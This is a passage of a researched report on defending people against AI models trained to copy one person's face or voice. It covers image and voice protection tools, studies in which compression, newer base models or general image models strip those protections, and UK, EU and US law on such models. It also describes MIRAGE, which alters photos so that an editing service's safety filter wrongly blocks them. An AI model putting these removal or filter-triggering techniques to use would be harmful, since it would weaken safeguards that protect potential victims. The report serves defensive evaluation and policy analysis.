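Le and colleagues tested Anti-DreamBooth on 50 people from a face dataset, with four photographs of each. Software found no face in 7 percent of the pictures generated after training on unprotected photographs, and in 63 percent after training on protected ones. Protection also lowered the average similarity of the detected faces to the real person from 0.63 to 0.33, but on a second dataset only from 0.68 to 0.50. Forty participants also judged sets of six generated pictures. With protection, the average number per set that showed the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16, and the average number of good quality fell from 4.72 to 0.42.

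To test PhotoGuard, Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits of protected pictures with the same edits of the originals, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The score was 0.75 for random noise of the same strength, and 0.58 and 0.50 for the two versions of PhotoGuard. The protection clearly changed the edits, but the score does not measure whether an edited photograph could still embarrass someone.

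Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 members of the artist community. More than 92 percent were willing to post artwork with the small changes that Glaze normally makes. Artists rated the protection successful about 93 percent of the time, and 87.2 percent of the time when only a quarter of an artist's online work was protected.

### Tests on artists' work

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and a similar tool called Mist on the work of ten artists. They trained one set of models on protected art and another on unprotected art, then asked online workers which imitations were better. If a protection had no effect, workers would prefer the imitation from protected art 50 percent of the time. With the most effective countermeasure against the protections, the median artist's figure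 was above 40 percent for every tool.

Even when nobody tried to defeat it, Glaze also did worse than its developers had reported. People preferred 30 percent of the imitations from models trained on Glaze-protected art, whereas the original results implied at most 10 percent. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in the training software. Most of their judges were not artists and might have missed details that a professional would notice, but many art buyers would miss them too.

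Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study. A year later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that software could learn to recognise and remove several protections, including Glaze. The software detected 99.98 percent of pictures treated with NightShade, a related tool that teaches models false associations, and flagged no untreated pictures. According to LightShed's project page, people had downloaded Glaze and NightShade more than 8.8 million times in total.

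Defeating a protection no longer requires specialised software. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose image models to remove six kinds of protection in eight case studies. In the four direct comparisons, these models did better than tools built for the purpose. More capable image models removed protections more successfully, so protections will probably become less effective as image generators improve.

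### Everyday compression and newer models

A protection can also fail without an attack, because websites and phones routinely compress and resize pictures. PhotoGuard appeared in February 2023, and by April *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) had shown that ordinary compression undermined it. Le and colleagues described Anti-DreamBooth as reasonably robust to compression, but in their mildest test, compression cut the share of generated pictures without a detectable face from 63 to 19 percent. It also raised similarity to the real person from 0.33 to 0.49, which undid about half of the protection.

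Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, both compressed and resized protected portraits, as often happens when people share a picture. They scored how closely the output from a protected portrait matched the output from the original. The score for one method, designed to survive compression on social networks, rose from 0.51 to 0.88, so the protection had lost most of its effect. PhotoGuard rose from 0.54 to 0.65 in a test with talking-face videos, and FaceLock, a newer method, rose from 0.52 to 0.60 in a test with edited photographs. The damage varies, and users have no easy way to find out how much protection is left.

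Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) published the most recent comparison in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*. They trained adapters on four photographs of each person, then calculated a score by multiplying the share of generated pictures with a detectable face by the similarity of those faces to the person. A lower score means better protection. They also developed PDM, one of the methods compared.

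| What happened to the photographs | No protection | Anti-DreamBooth | PhotoGuard | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.406 | 0.308 | 0.172 | 0.070 |
| Ordinary compression | 0.420 | 0.399 | 0.408 | 0.123 |
| Reduction to half size | 0.415 | 0.366 | 0.404 | 0.176 |
| Training on a newer base model | 0.662 | 0.693 | 0.687 | 0.461 |
| Deliberate cleaning with an image model | 0.408 | 0.409 | 0.413 | 0.411 |

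PDM takes about one second per photograph on a consumer graphics card, compared with 92 seconds for Anti-DreamBooth, and it survives ordinary handling much better. But it did not help against deliberate cleaning. The "newer" base model is Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, and none of the older protections tested had any effect on it. Photographs protected against the models of 2022 may therefore have no protection against the generators people use today.

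*Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes only 5 percent of a picture's pixels, which makes the alteration much harder to see. The method cut facial similarity from 0.71 to 0.08 on one dataset, but ordinary compression, blurring or resizing largely restored it. The method also has no effect on reference conditioning with a face encoder, because it disrupts a component that those systems do not use to read the face.

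### Voices

*E2E-VGuard* (2025) divides voice protections into two groups. Some, including AntiFake, protect against cloning from a short clip, while others protect against fine-tuning. The first group matters more for fraud, which rarely requires training.

*De-AntiFake* (2025) tested three protections against six cloning methods and concluded that the protections could fail to prevent cloning. The researchers also tried to design a protection that would survive their own removal method, but this remained difficult even with full access to the removal model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, also judged existing defences ineffective, though they were proposing a replacement aimed at fine-tuning. *RVCBench* (2026), a set of tests for voice cloning, compares SafeSpeech with random noise of similar strength. This comparison is useful because almost any disturbance might make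 a clone sound worse, so a protection is only worth using if it works better than random noise.

### Why the protector is at a disadvantage

The protector has to act first. Let M_t be the set of all base models and training methods available at time t, and let S(m, x + δ) be the likeness that method m achieves from a posted photograph. The protector needs to keep

max_{m∈M_t} S(m, x + δ)

low for as long as the photograph could do harm. But δ is fixed once someone has copied the picture, while new methods keep joining M_t, so the maximum can rise but never fall. Posting a better-protected version later does not change the copies that other people already have. Glaze 2.1 could not help artists whose earlier work was already in circulation, as Hönig and colleagues point out.

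Salman and colleagues propose that each AI developer offer a tool for protecting pictures and train its future models to respond to the changes the tool makes. This could keep old protections working, but only in models whose developers take part, and a stranger could choose an open-weight model from a developer that does not.

Unprotected photographs are another weakness. *BlurGuard* (2025), which presents another protection against editing, acknowledges that protecting an image is useless once an unprotected copy is public. Training uses several photographs, so protecting only some of them might still spoil the result. Two studies tested this with four photographs per person.

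| Protected photographs | Anti-DreamBooth: pictures with no detectable face | Anti-DreamBooth: facial similarity | Yang and colleagues: pictures with no detectable face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 63% | 0.33 | 93% |
| 3 of 4 | 50% | 0.43 | 88% |
| 2 of 4 | 29% | 0.53 | 69% |
| 1 of 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 33% |
| None | 7% | 0.63 | – |

Anti-DreamBooth had almost no effect when only one in four photographs was protected. Someone with 100 old pictures online who adds 25 protected ones a year would need four years before half were protected. In practice, protection is weaker than the table shows, because a stranger needs only a handful of photographs and may find enough unprotected ones among the old pictures. Glaze did much better in its developers' test with a quarter of the art protected, but that test was about artistic style and relied on artists' ratings, so it is weak evidence about faces.

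People often have no chance to alter pictures of themselves before others publish them. Friends share holiday pictures, employers publish staff pages and schools print yearbooks, which allegedly supplied source pictures in the Tennessee lawsuit over Grok. Le and colleagues suggest that social media sites could apply the protection to everyone's uploads, with support from lawmakers. A site could do this after its own compression, which would avoid one common cause of failure. At PDM's speed, protecting 100 million photographs a day would occupy about 1,200 consumer graphics cards around the clock. A large company could afford that, but it would not protect pictures that other people already have.

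### Whether a partial obstacle still helps

Defenders of these tools do not generally promise complete protection. Salman and colleagues note that people could forge photographs long before AI, and they aim only to make forgery harder again. Shan and colleagues point out that legal action can take years, and that artists who stop posting their work lose their main way of finding customers. For these artists, a tool that spoils some imitations may be better than waiting for legal action or no longer posting.

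Some of the evidence supports this argument. In Le and colleagues' study, a person who trained on protected photographs without any special effort got far fewer usable pictures. PDM's results suggest newer protections can keep much of this effect after compression. A casual user who gets distorted faces may give up, particularly if they don't know why the training failed.

But the obstacle is smaller than it looks, because generating more pictures costs almost nothing. At the rate in the user study, a model trained on protected photographs would still show the right person in about one in five pictures, though most of its pictures would be of poor quality. Poor quality may stop a forged photograph from passing as news, but a distorted nude with a recognisable face can still humiliate its subject.

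The argument also assumes that casual misuse involves training on the pictures exactly as their owner prepared them. Often a website has already compressed them, and the user picks whichever base model is popular. Many casual users do not train a model at all and instead upload one photograph to an editing service. *MIRAGE* (2026) addresses this case by altering the photograph so that the service's safety filter wrongly classifies it as prohibited content and blocks any edit the user requests. This worked more than 88 percent of the time on several commercial services. However, it could also block harmless edits by the photograph's owner. It also depends on a filter that the company can change at any time and that a model on someone's own computer may not have.

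These studies measure how pictures and recordings change, and none followed people who use the tools to see whether strangers made fewer fakes of them. The practical benefit also depends on how people behave. Hönig and colleagues warn that artists who trust a weak tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The same could happen with family photographs. A protection that takes one second per photograph may be worth using on pictures someone would post anyway, but it is a poor reason to post pictures they would otherwise keep private.

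## Which laws reach the making of a person-specific model

Altering photographs and hardening model weights against fine-tuning cannot stop a stranger who trains at home, so protection depends heavily on the law. Lawmakers can forbid any of five acts: training the model, possessing the model file, supplying it to others, generating pictures or speech with it, and publishing the result. A law against training could apply before anyone is harmed, but at that stage the stranger's file looks much like one an actor might commission of herself. The wrong is easier to recognise once the result is published, but the damage may already be done by then.

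### Laws that wait for publication

The main federal law in the United States applies at the last stage, when images are published. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and it covers convincing computer-made forgeries as well as real photographs. The maximum sentence is two years if the person depicted is an adult and three if the person is a child. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't cover training an adapter or the adapter file itself, because the file is a set of numbers that depicts nobody until someone uses it. It also doesn't cover forged nudes that their maker keeps private.

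In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a broader rule that would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice, whether or not the imitation is sexual. The draft did not cover training a model or generating imitations privately.

Critics of this approach argue that it acts too late and leaves victims to find the material themselves. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Only eight had live manipulated images. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's name and portrait or biography next to links to tools for making such images. A gateway page may contain no forged picture, so a rule against publishing forgeries would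 not cover it.

### England and Wales: from the picture to the tool

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended English criminal law to steps taken before an image is shared. It created offences of intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, and of requesting one. Such an image looks like a photograph or film of a real person in an intimate state but is not one. The creator can be guilty even if nobody else sees it. The requesting offence fits a forum user who posts a colleague's photograph and asks a more skilled member to make a nude image of her.

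Section 99 of the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use as a generator of purported intimate images, or to supply or offer one. The maximum sentence is three years. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so an adapter qualifies. An adapter does nothing without a base model, but the definition of a generator includes things that only facilitate the creation of an image.

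A particular file's purpose is harder to decide, since the same face adapter can be used to make birthday cards or forged nudes. Section 99 uses an objective test based on how the maker's conduct would look to a reasonable observer who took everything relevant into account, so prosecutors do not have to prove what the maker intended. A court could consider the file's name and sample pictures, the messages in which a customer ordered it, or a sexual adapter stored in the same folder. Without such evidence, an ordinary face adapter of a colleague would probably fall outside the offence.

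The offence does not require a named target, so it can cover adapters that a law limited to person-specific models would not. Someone who makes an adapter that adds sexual content in general could be guilty if a reasonable person would think it was meant for pictures of real people.

The wording can also cover people who have done nothing wrong. Consent is not part of the basic offence, because a purported intimate image remains one even when its subject agrees to it. On a literal reading, a performer who trains an adapter to make nude pictures of herself has made a generator. She would have to rely on a defence by proving that she "took all reasonable steps" to prevent images being made of a person without that person's consent. Keeping the file on her own computer might be enough.

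A company that runs a model on its own machines could point to a consent check, a filter on requests and a record of closing abusive accounts. It is less clear what would be enough for someone who publishes open weights, since they lose control of every copy and section 99 does not list the required steps. The developer of a general image generator should rarely need the defence, because few reasonable people would say that FLUX.1 exists to make fake nudes. A developer who keeps sexual material in the training data and advertises the results would be at greater legal risk.

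Hosting sites also supply files, and the UK Parliament gave them a separate protection. A site commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know the file was a generator when the user provided it and promptly removes it once it knows. The protection gives sites little reason to look for such files, so an adapter under a neutral name could stay online until someone reports it. A site that ignores a convincing report loses the protection, and managers who consent to the offence or connive in it can also be guilty.

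Section 99 contains no possession offence, so someone who downloads an adapter of an actress to make nudes of her does not break it by keeping the file. They commit an offence if they alter the file for that purpose, pass it on, or use it to create an image. A possession offence would let police act on a file found on a laptop without having to prove who trained it, but it would also expose people to prosecution for files they had downloaded and never used.

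The rule on images of children is stricter. Section 72 of the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. There is no "all reasonable steps" defence, but a person caught with such a file can avoid conviction by proving that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. At the end of July 2026, a month after the milder offence came into force, the official text still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning that it was not yet in force.

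The older Fraud Act 2006 covers some non-sexual models. It makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or possess an article for use in fraud, and defines articles to include electronic data. A voice model trained to impersonate someone in a call asking their father for money fits that description. The maximum sentence is ten years for making such a model and five for possessing one. But prosecutors have to connect the model with fraud, so the Act doesn't cover one made for a fake political speech or a cruel joke.

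### The European ban

The European Union regulates the tool mainly as a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI "nudification" apps to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

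The ban applies to AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It covers audio as well as pictures and video, so a cloned voice in a sexual recording can fall under it, whereas the English offences cover only images. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

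The ban applies to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service, if making such material is the system's intended purpose. It also applies to them if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can obtain it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Suitable safeguards could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Safeguards can be imperfect, but they must match the state of the art and prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

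Whether a deployer, meaning someone who uses a system under their own authority, breaks the ban depends only on their purpose. An advertising agency does not break it if a poorly protected image generator accidentally produces a nude while the agency is making shampoo pictures. The agency does break it if it sets out to make a forged nude, even if the system is well protected and the agency has to circumvent its safeguards.

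None of this forbids training itself. The European Parliament and Council state in the regulation's preamble that providers may keep developing the technical capability. For open weights, much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification", for which the ban sets no threshold. Suppose a base model cannot draw nudes until a user adds an adapter. Loading a ready-made adapter is trivial, and even training one may take only fifteen minutes, but either step greatly changes what the model can do. If regulators judge a modification by the effort it takes, developers of open weights will have to consider the adapters already in circulation, whereas if they judge it by its effect, developers will mostly be responsible for the model as they released it.

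The preamble gives some support to the second view, because it says developers' duty to correct misuse depends on what is reasonable for the way they released the system, such as an open-source release. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines about the ban until 8 January 2027, and the final version could reduce the uncertainty.

It is also doubtful that an adapter is an "AI system". The preamble to the original AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface, and an adapter is less than a whole model. A website where visitors choose an actress's adapter and generate pictures with it is therefore probably a system, but the same adapter offered only as a download probably is not. English law avoids this problem by using the word "thing".

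A hobbyist may fall outside the AI Act for another reason. The Act defines placing a system on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supplier charges nothing. Someone who uploads free adapters as a hobby can argue that this is not a commercial activity. The argument would be weaker for the prolific uploaders on Civitai who earned the site's virtual currency from their models.

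Purely personal use is the largest gap. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity, so the ban on use does not apply to a man who makes nudes of his neighbour for himself. Lawyers could argue that a man who assembles a base model, an adapter and an interface at home is instead a provider, because a provider can put a system into service "for own use" and the exception for personal activity mentions only deployers. This would stretch a law written mainly for products and organisations, and the ban is so new that no court has ruled on the argument.

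For private people, the EU relies more on national criminal law. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to punish those who make and then publish sexually explicit forgeries of a person, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 2027 to comply. They may also punish private creation, but the directive does not require it.

One exception in the new ban could be read to allow face swaps in pornography. Under it, a system does not count as manipulating material if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. The preamble gives harmless examples, such as brightening an existing picture, but putting a colleague's face on the performer in a pornographic film also meets both conditions. A court would probably treat the result as newly generated material about the colleague, since she was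 never in the film, but clearer wording would have avoided the argument.

The European Commission defends a ban on tools on the grounds that other remedies come too late. Its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen calls removal after the harm, or mere transparency about it, "not nearly enough". Shultz and colleagues agree with the aim but want the ban to also cover the misuse of open-weight models and gateway pages, which usually send visitors to an AI system rather than supply one. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament have complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lack a proper framework for enforcing the ban, so enforcement may start slowly there.

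### American rules on tools for copying one person

The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill, describes a person-specific model more exactly than any law in force does. It would give every individual, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Eight Democrats and eight Republicans introduced it on 20 May 2026, and on 24 June the Judiciary Committee reported it to the full Senate with a substitute text. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

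A digital replica is a new, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. Someone who publishes one without permission would be liable for damages. The bill also covers anyone who makes available to the public a product or service that meets one of three conditions:

- its primary design is to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual" without authorisation;
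- it has only limited commercial significance apart from that use;
- its supplier markets it for that use, or knowingly works with someone who does.

An adapter listed on a public website under an actress's name fits the first condition almost perfectly. A base model, a face encoder and a service that clones any voice from three seconds of speech do not, because nobody designed them around one identified person. The bill protects suppliers of such general tools from liability for replicas that their users publish. The supplier of a trained adapter could therefore owe damages, while the supplier of an encoder that produces nearly the same picture from one photograph would owe nothing unless they promoted it for copying particular people.

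The bill would apply only to someone who makes the tool available to the public, so it would not cover private training or possession. It would probably also not cover a freelancer who trains an adapter to order and sends it to a single customer.

The committee's changes move the bill further from the making of replicas and towards their use. The version of 20 May excused a replica "produced or used" in news, commentary or parody, among other things. The substitute's exceptions refer only to use, and its other provisions now generally cover replicas whose use was unauthorised, rather than unauthorised replicas. The change makes sense for pictures and recordings, but it leaves the position of tools unclear. For example, a satirist might publish an adapter of a president so that others can make parodies. The exceptions depend on how a replica is used, but nobody has made one yet when the adapter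 is published.

Hosting sites would become liable only after a valid notice or court order, or if they deliberately avoided receiving one. They could avoid liability by removing the file as soon as feasible. Sites that mainly publish users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the "digital fingerprint" of a reported replica, such as its hash. That duty covers works that embody a replica, such as pictures and recordings, but not the tools that make them. So if someone uploaded the same adapter again under a new name, the person it depicts would have to find it and send another notice, even though a hash list could easily catch the copy.

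An individual would owe at least $5,000 for an unlawful tool. An online service would owe at least $25,000 if it had made a good-faith effort to comply and at least $750,000 if it had not. An injured person could instead claim their actual losses plus the supplier's profits if the total were higher. The most prolific account among Civitai's "Celebrity" uploaders shared 975 models. If one person published that many unauthorised models after the law took effect, and each counted as a separate product, the minimum would be about $4.9 million (975 × $5,000).

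The bill is also stricter about consent than the voice services are. A licence from a living adult could last at most ten years and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. An actor who licensed her voice for a cookery course would therefore have a stronger case against someone who used it in a political advertisement.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is broader in that it does not require a tool to target a specifically identified individual. It makes people liable for making available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. A general face-swapping or voice-cloning service might fall under it if a court decided that unauthorised copying was the service's main function. The US Senate bill would leave this law in place because it preserves state rules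 that existed on 2 January 2025 on digital replicas and on tools that can make them.

Chris Coons, the bill's lead sponsor, has argued that a schoolchild deserves this protection as much as a film star. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the 2025 version. It warned that the phrase "primarily designed" would do little to protect developers, because a bare allegation would be enough to target a tool, and that the bill would give rights holders a veto over new technology.

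The 2026 text addresses part of this objection. It requires notice or knowledge before anyone is liable and sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice. The procedure still favours the person who complains. A notice needs only an electronic signature, while an uploader contesting it must sign before a notary and accept that a US court may hear the case. Even then, the site may choose not to restore the file. A hobbyist with a lawful parody model might well decide not to contest a notice.

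### Data protection law

Of these laws, only the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers training regardless of the model's purpose. Photographs, recordings and messages of an identifiable person are personal data, and anyone who collects them and trains a model on them needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest. Companies that train AI models often rely on legitimate interest.

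The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains that second basis in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which it adopted for public consultation in July 2026. The guidelines concern private organisations that collect training data from the internet. Such an organisation must pursue a legitimate interest, the data must be necessary for that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

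The guidelines deal mainly with large-scale scraping, and several of their allowances would be of little use to someone training on one person. An organisation may be exempt from informing people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A company that scraped data about ten million strangers could plausibly claim this exemption, but not one that trained on a single woman it could message through her profile page. The EDPB also suggests replacing real data with synthetic or anonymised data where feasible, which would defeat the purpose of a model meant to reproduce her. A company that secretly trained a model of a named private person would therefore find it very hard to rely on legitimate interest.

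The finished model file can also count as personal data. In a 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board gave the example of a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to mimic their voice, and concluded that such a model cannot be anonymous. The person can then demand access to the file or, in many cases, its deletion. A company that keeps the file or offers it for download also needs a legal basis for doing so.

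The GDPR's main limit here is the household exemption, which excludes an individual's "purely personal or household activity". The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this narrowly. In 2003 it refused the exemption to a Swedish parish volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 it refused it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Someone who uploads an adapter for anyone to download would lose the exemption because, like the volunteer, he has made the material public. He would have a much stronger claim to the exemption if he copied a neighbour's photographs, trained the model at home and showed the results to nobody. A court might still decide that secretly building a model of another person is not "purely" personal or household activity, but the victim would first have to learn that the model exists.

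### What remains uncovered

The table sets out which acts each law covers. An entry under "making" includes training.

| Law | Making | Possessing | Supplying | Generating | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Take It Down Act | No | No | No | No | Intimate images |
| Denmark, proposal of 2025 | No | No | No | No | Realistic imitations |
| England and Wales, creation and request offences | No | No | No | Intimate images | Separate offence |
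| England and Wales, section 99 | Tools for intimate images | No | Tools for intimate images | No | No |
| England and Wales, section 72 (not in force in July 2026) | Tools for child abuse images | Yes | Yes | Older offences | Older offences |
| EU, ban in the AI Act | Perhaps, for own use | No | Systems on the market | Yes, except personal use | No |
| US, NO FAKES bill | No | No | Tools for one identified person, if public | No | Realistic replicas |
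| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | No | No | Tools mainly for unauthorised copying | No | Voice and likeness |
| EU, GDPR | Yes, except household use | Yes, except household use | Yes | Yes, except household use | Yes |

Outside data protection law, the rules on making a model almost all concern sexual images. Someone who trains a face adapter of a local councillor to show her taking a bribe breaks neither section 99 nor the European ban. If he publishes the picture, defamation law may help her, and so might the Danish proposal or the American bill where they applied. The AI Act also requires providers of generative systems to mark their output as artificial, and a four-month grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. A mark may warn viewers, but it doesn't stop anyone from training the adapter, and someone generating pictures at home may be able to leave the mark out.

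The law protects people even less against written imitation. The American bill covers voices and visual likenesses, and the sexual offences cover images, so neither applies to a former partner who trains a model on old chat messages. He commits fraud if he uses the model to trick someone out of money, and he may commit harassment if he uses it to torment the person it imitates. Before he does either, only data protection law could apply, and he would claim the household exemption.

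Profiling produces no replica of anyone, so the GDPR is the only law in the table that covers it. The GDPR applies to an employer who infers an applicant's politics or illnesses from years of posts, with or without fine-tuning, and it has stricter rules for such information. A stalker who builds a profile of one woman on his own computer may fall within the GDPR's household exemption until he acts on what he has learned. The AI Act classes many recruitment systems as high-risk, but the European Parliament and Council postponed the main duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR.

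## Whether a rule against the training itself can be enforced

Lawmakers could close many of the remaining gaps by making it an offence to train a person-specific model without that person's consent. But the police would have to find out that the training had happened, and fifteen minutes' work on a home computer leaves them little evidence.

### Why compute reporting would miss it

Some AI rules already depend on how much computing a training run uses. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose under the AI Act if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes a systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission. Someone who fine-tunes another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses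 more than one-third of the computing used to train the original.

A top consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can perform about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at a precision common in training. In fifteen minutes, or 900 seconds, it performs at most

1.65 × 10¹⁴ × 900 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁷

operations. Real runs use fewer, because no card works at full speed the whole time.

| Threshold | Operations | Fifteen-minute runs needed to reach it | Time for one card at full speed |
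|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of a small example model | 2.5 × 10²² | 168,000 | 4.8 years |
| One-third of 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 224,000 | 6.4 years |
| General-purpose model | 10²³ | 670,000 | 19 years |
| Presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 67 million | 1,900 years |

The first row uses 7.5 × 10²² operations, which PPC Land reports as the smallest computing figure among eight example models in the Commission's guidelines. The second row matters because hobbyists often won't know how much computing the base model took. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that in that case, people who modify a model can use the general thresholds. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the resulting limits as one-third of 10²³ and one-third of 10²⁵. Under the relative rule, a fifteen-minute run would count only if the base model itself had taken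 less than 45 minutes to train on the same card.

The thresholds are also too high to cover much larger projects. HyperLoRA, the portrait system that avoids training on each new person, took about 3,840 card-hours to train. Even at 10¹⁵ operations a second per card, that would be 1.4 × 10²² operations, less than half of the limit in the second row. A company that sold 100,000 fifteen-minute training jobs would use about as much computation on all of them together.

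Lawmakers could set a lower threshold, but a single graphics card can pass 10¹⁷ operations in ten minutes, whether it is training on photographs of a person or of anything else. Nearly everyone who trains a model at home would have to report it, and the reports would not show whose photographs they had used. Compute reporting can serve its purpose of alerting regulators when a company is training a large base model, but it can't help them find a person-specific model.

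### What the other evidence proves

To prove an offence of training without consent, prosecutors would have to show who trained the model and whom it depicts. If the offence depended on a harmful purpose, they would have to prove that too. Six kinds of evidence could help prove these points.

| Evidence | Who trained the model | Whom it depicts | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of a hosted training service | The account holder, if the details are genuine | The people in the uploaded files | Seldom clear |
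| A model on a hosting site | The uploader, or someone the uploader copied | Often clear from the name or a test picture | Sometimes clear from the description and samples |
| Payments | Only who paid and who received the money | Seldom clear | Shows a sale, not what the buyer wanted |
| A request for a commission | Who ordered it, and perhaps who accepted | Usually named | Often stated outright |
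| A victim's report | At most a suspicion | The victim | Clear only from images already made |
| A seized device | Probably its owner | The people in the training photographs | Often clear from saved images and messages |

Hosted records are the best evidence of the training itself, because they connect an account with a set of photographs at a known time. Their value depends on the company's cooperation, as the Grok cases show, though those involved no training. The man whom xAI sued in July 2026 had allegedly set up fake accounts, but reports about him helped start a criminal investigation, according to International Business Times UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) reports that in several other cases police failed to identify or prosecute suspects, and had difficulty tracing anonymous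 users, getting information from X and pursuing suspects overseas.

Investigators can load an uploaded model and see whose face appears, but the file is weaker evidence of who made it. The British government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act describes an anonymous webpage found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks child abuse images. The page linked to models with the likenesses of 128 named victims of sexual abuse. It left little doubt about whom the models depicted or what they were for, but it didn't identify the people who trained them.

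Commissions can provide the missing evidence of purpose, because a customer normally has to say who should appear and how. In England and Wales, requesting a purported intimate image has been an offence since February 2026. Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, written while the offence was still proposed, explains that a request could be implied, for example by accepting someone's offer to make such an image. The offence is harder to apply to a customer who asks for an adapter instead of a picture, because it concerns requests for images. The customer's message could still help convict the person who makes the adapter, because it shows what the customer wanted it for.

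A victim usually knows for certain that she never consented. She is less likely to know how someone made the image, and the image may not show whether it came from an adapter or an editing app. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces, calls intimate image abuse "vastly under-reported". Tokyo Weekender reports that one victim in a Japanese case involving female athletes is now in her forties, and that the source photograph dates from her first year of middle school. Few people would think to search for forgeries made from a picture that old.

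A seized computer can hold almost all the evidence, including the training photographs, the adapter, the pictures it produced and messages about them, but police need a reason to seize it. British border officers can scan a device for known child abuse images in about 15 seconds, according to the government's factsheet. The scan finds only files that match a police database. A similar scan for adapters would miss one that its owner had never shared, as would a hosting site's list of hashes.

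### Punishing the training once police have found it

An offence can be useful even if police rarely detect it. They seldom catch someone making a forgery in private either, but they may find the forgery later while searching for something else. A training offence would matter most when such a search uncovers a model but not enough evidence for any other charge.

That situation may be uncommon, because someone who trains a face adapter will normally generate a few pictures to see whether it works. If the pictures are intimate images of a colleague, English law already covers their creation. If he uploads the adapter for others to make nudes with, section 99 covers the supply. A training offence would add something if he had deleted the pictures, or if they were not sexual and he had not yet used them to deceive or harass anyone. In the second case, the prosecution would depend almost entirely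 on the absence of consent.

An offence of possessing the model would also be hard to discover, but it would be easier to prove because prosecutors would not have to establish who trained the model, in which country, or whether they did so before the law came into force. However, deleting the file ends the possession but does not undo the training, although it makes the training nearly impossible to prove.

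Britain's law against generators of child abuse images makes it an offence to possess one, and the government's factsheet says the offence targets people who adapt models for this purpose, not AI developers. These generators have no lawful private use, but ordinary face adapters have many, so a similar offence for face adapters would need an exception for consent.

After a conviction, the Crime and Policing Act lets courts order offenders to delete intimate images, as Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) explains. An adapter is not an image, so such an order might leave the offender with the means to make more. Courts can avoid this with a deprivation order, which takes away the whole device. The Crown Prosecution Service has reminded prosecutors to ask for these orders early, so that offenders don't get their devices back with the images still on them. Neither order removes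 copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Cases so far

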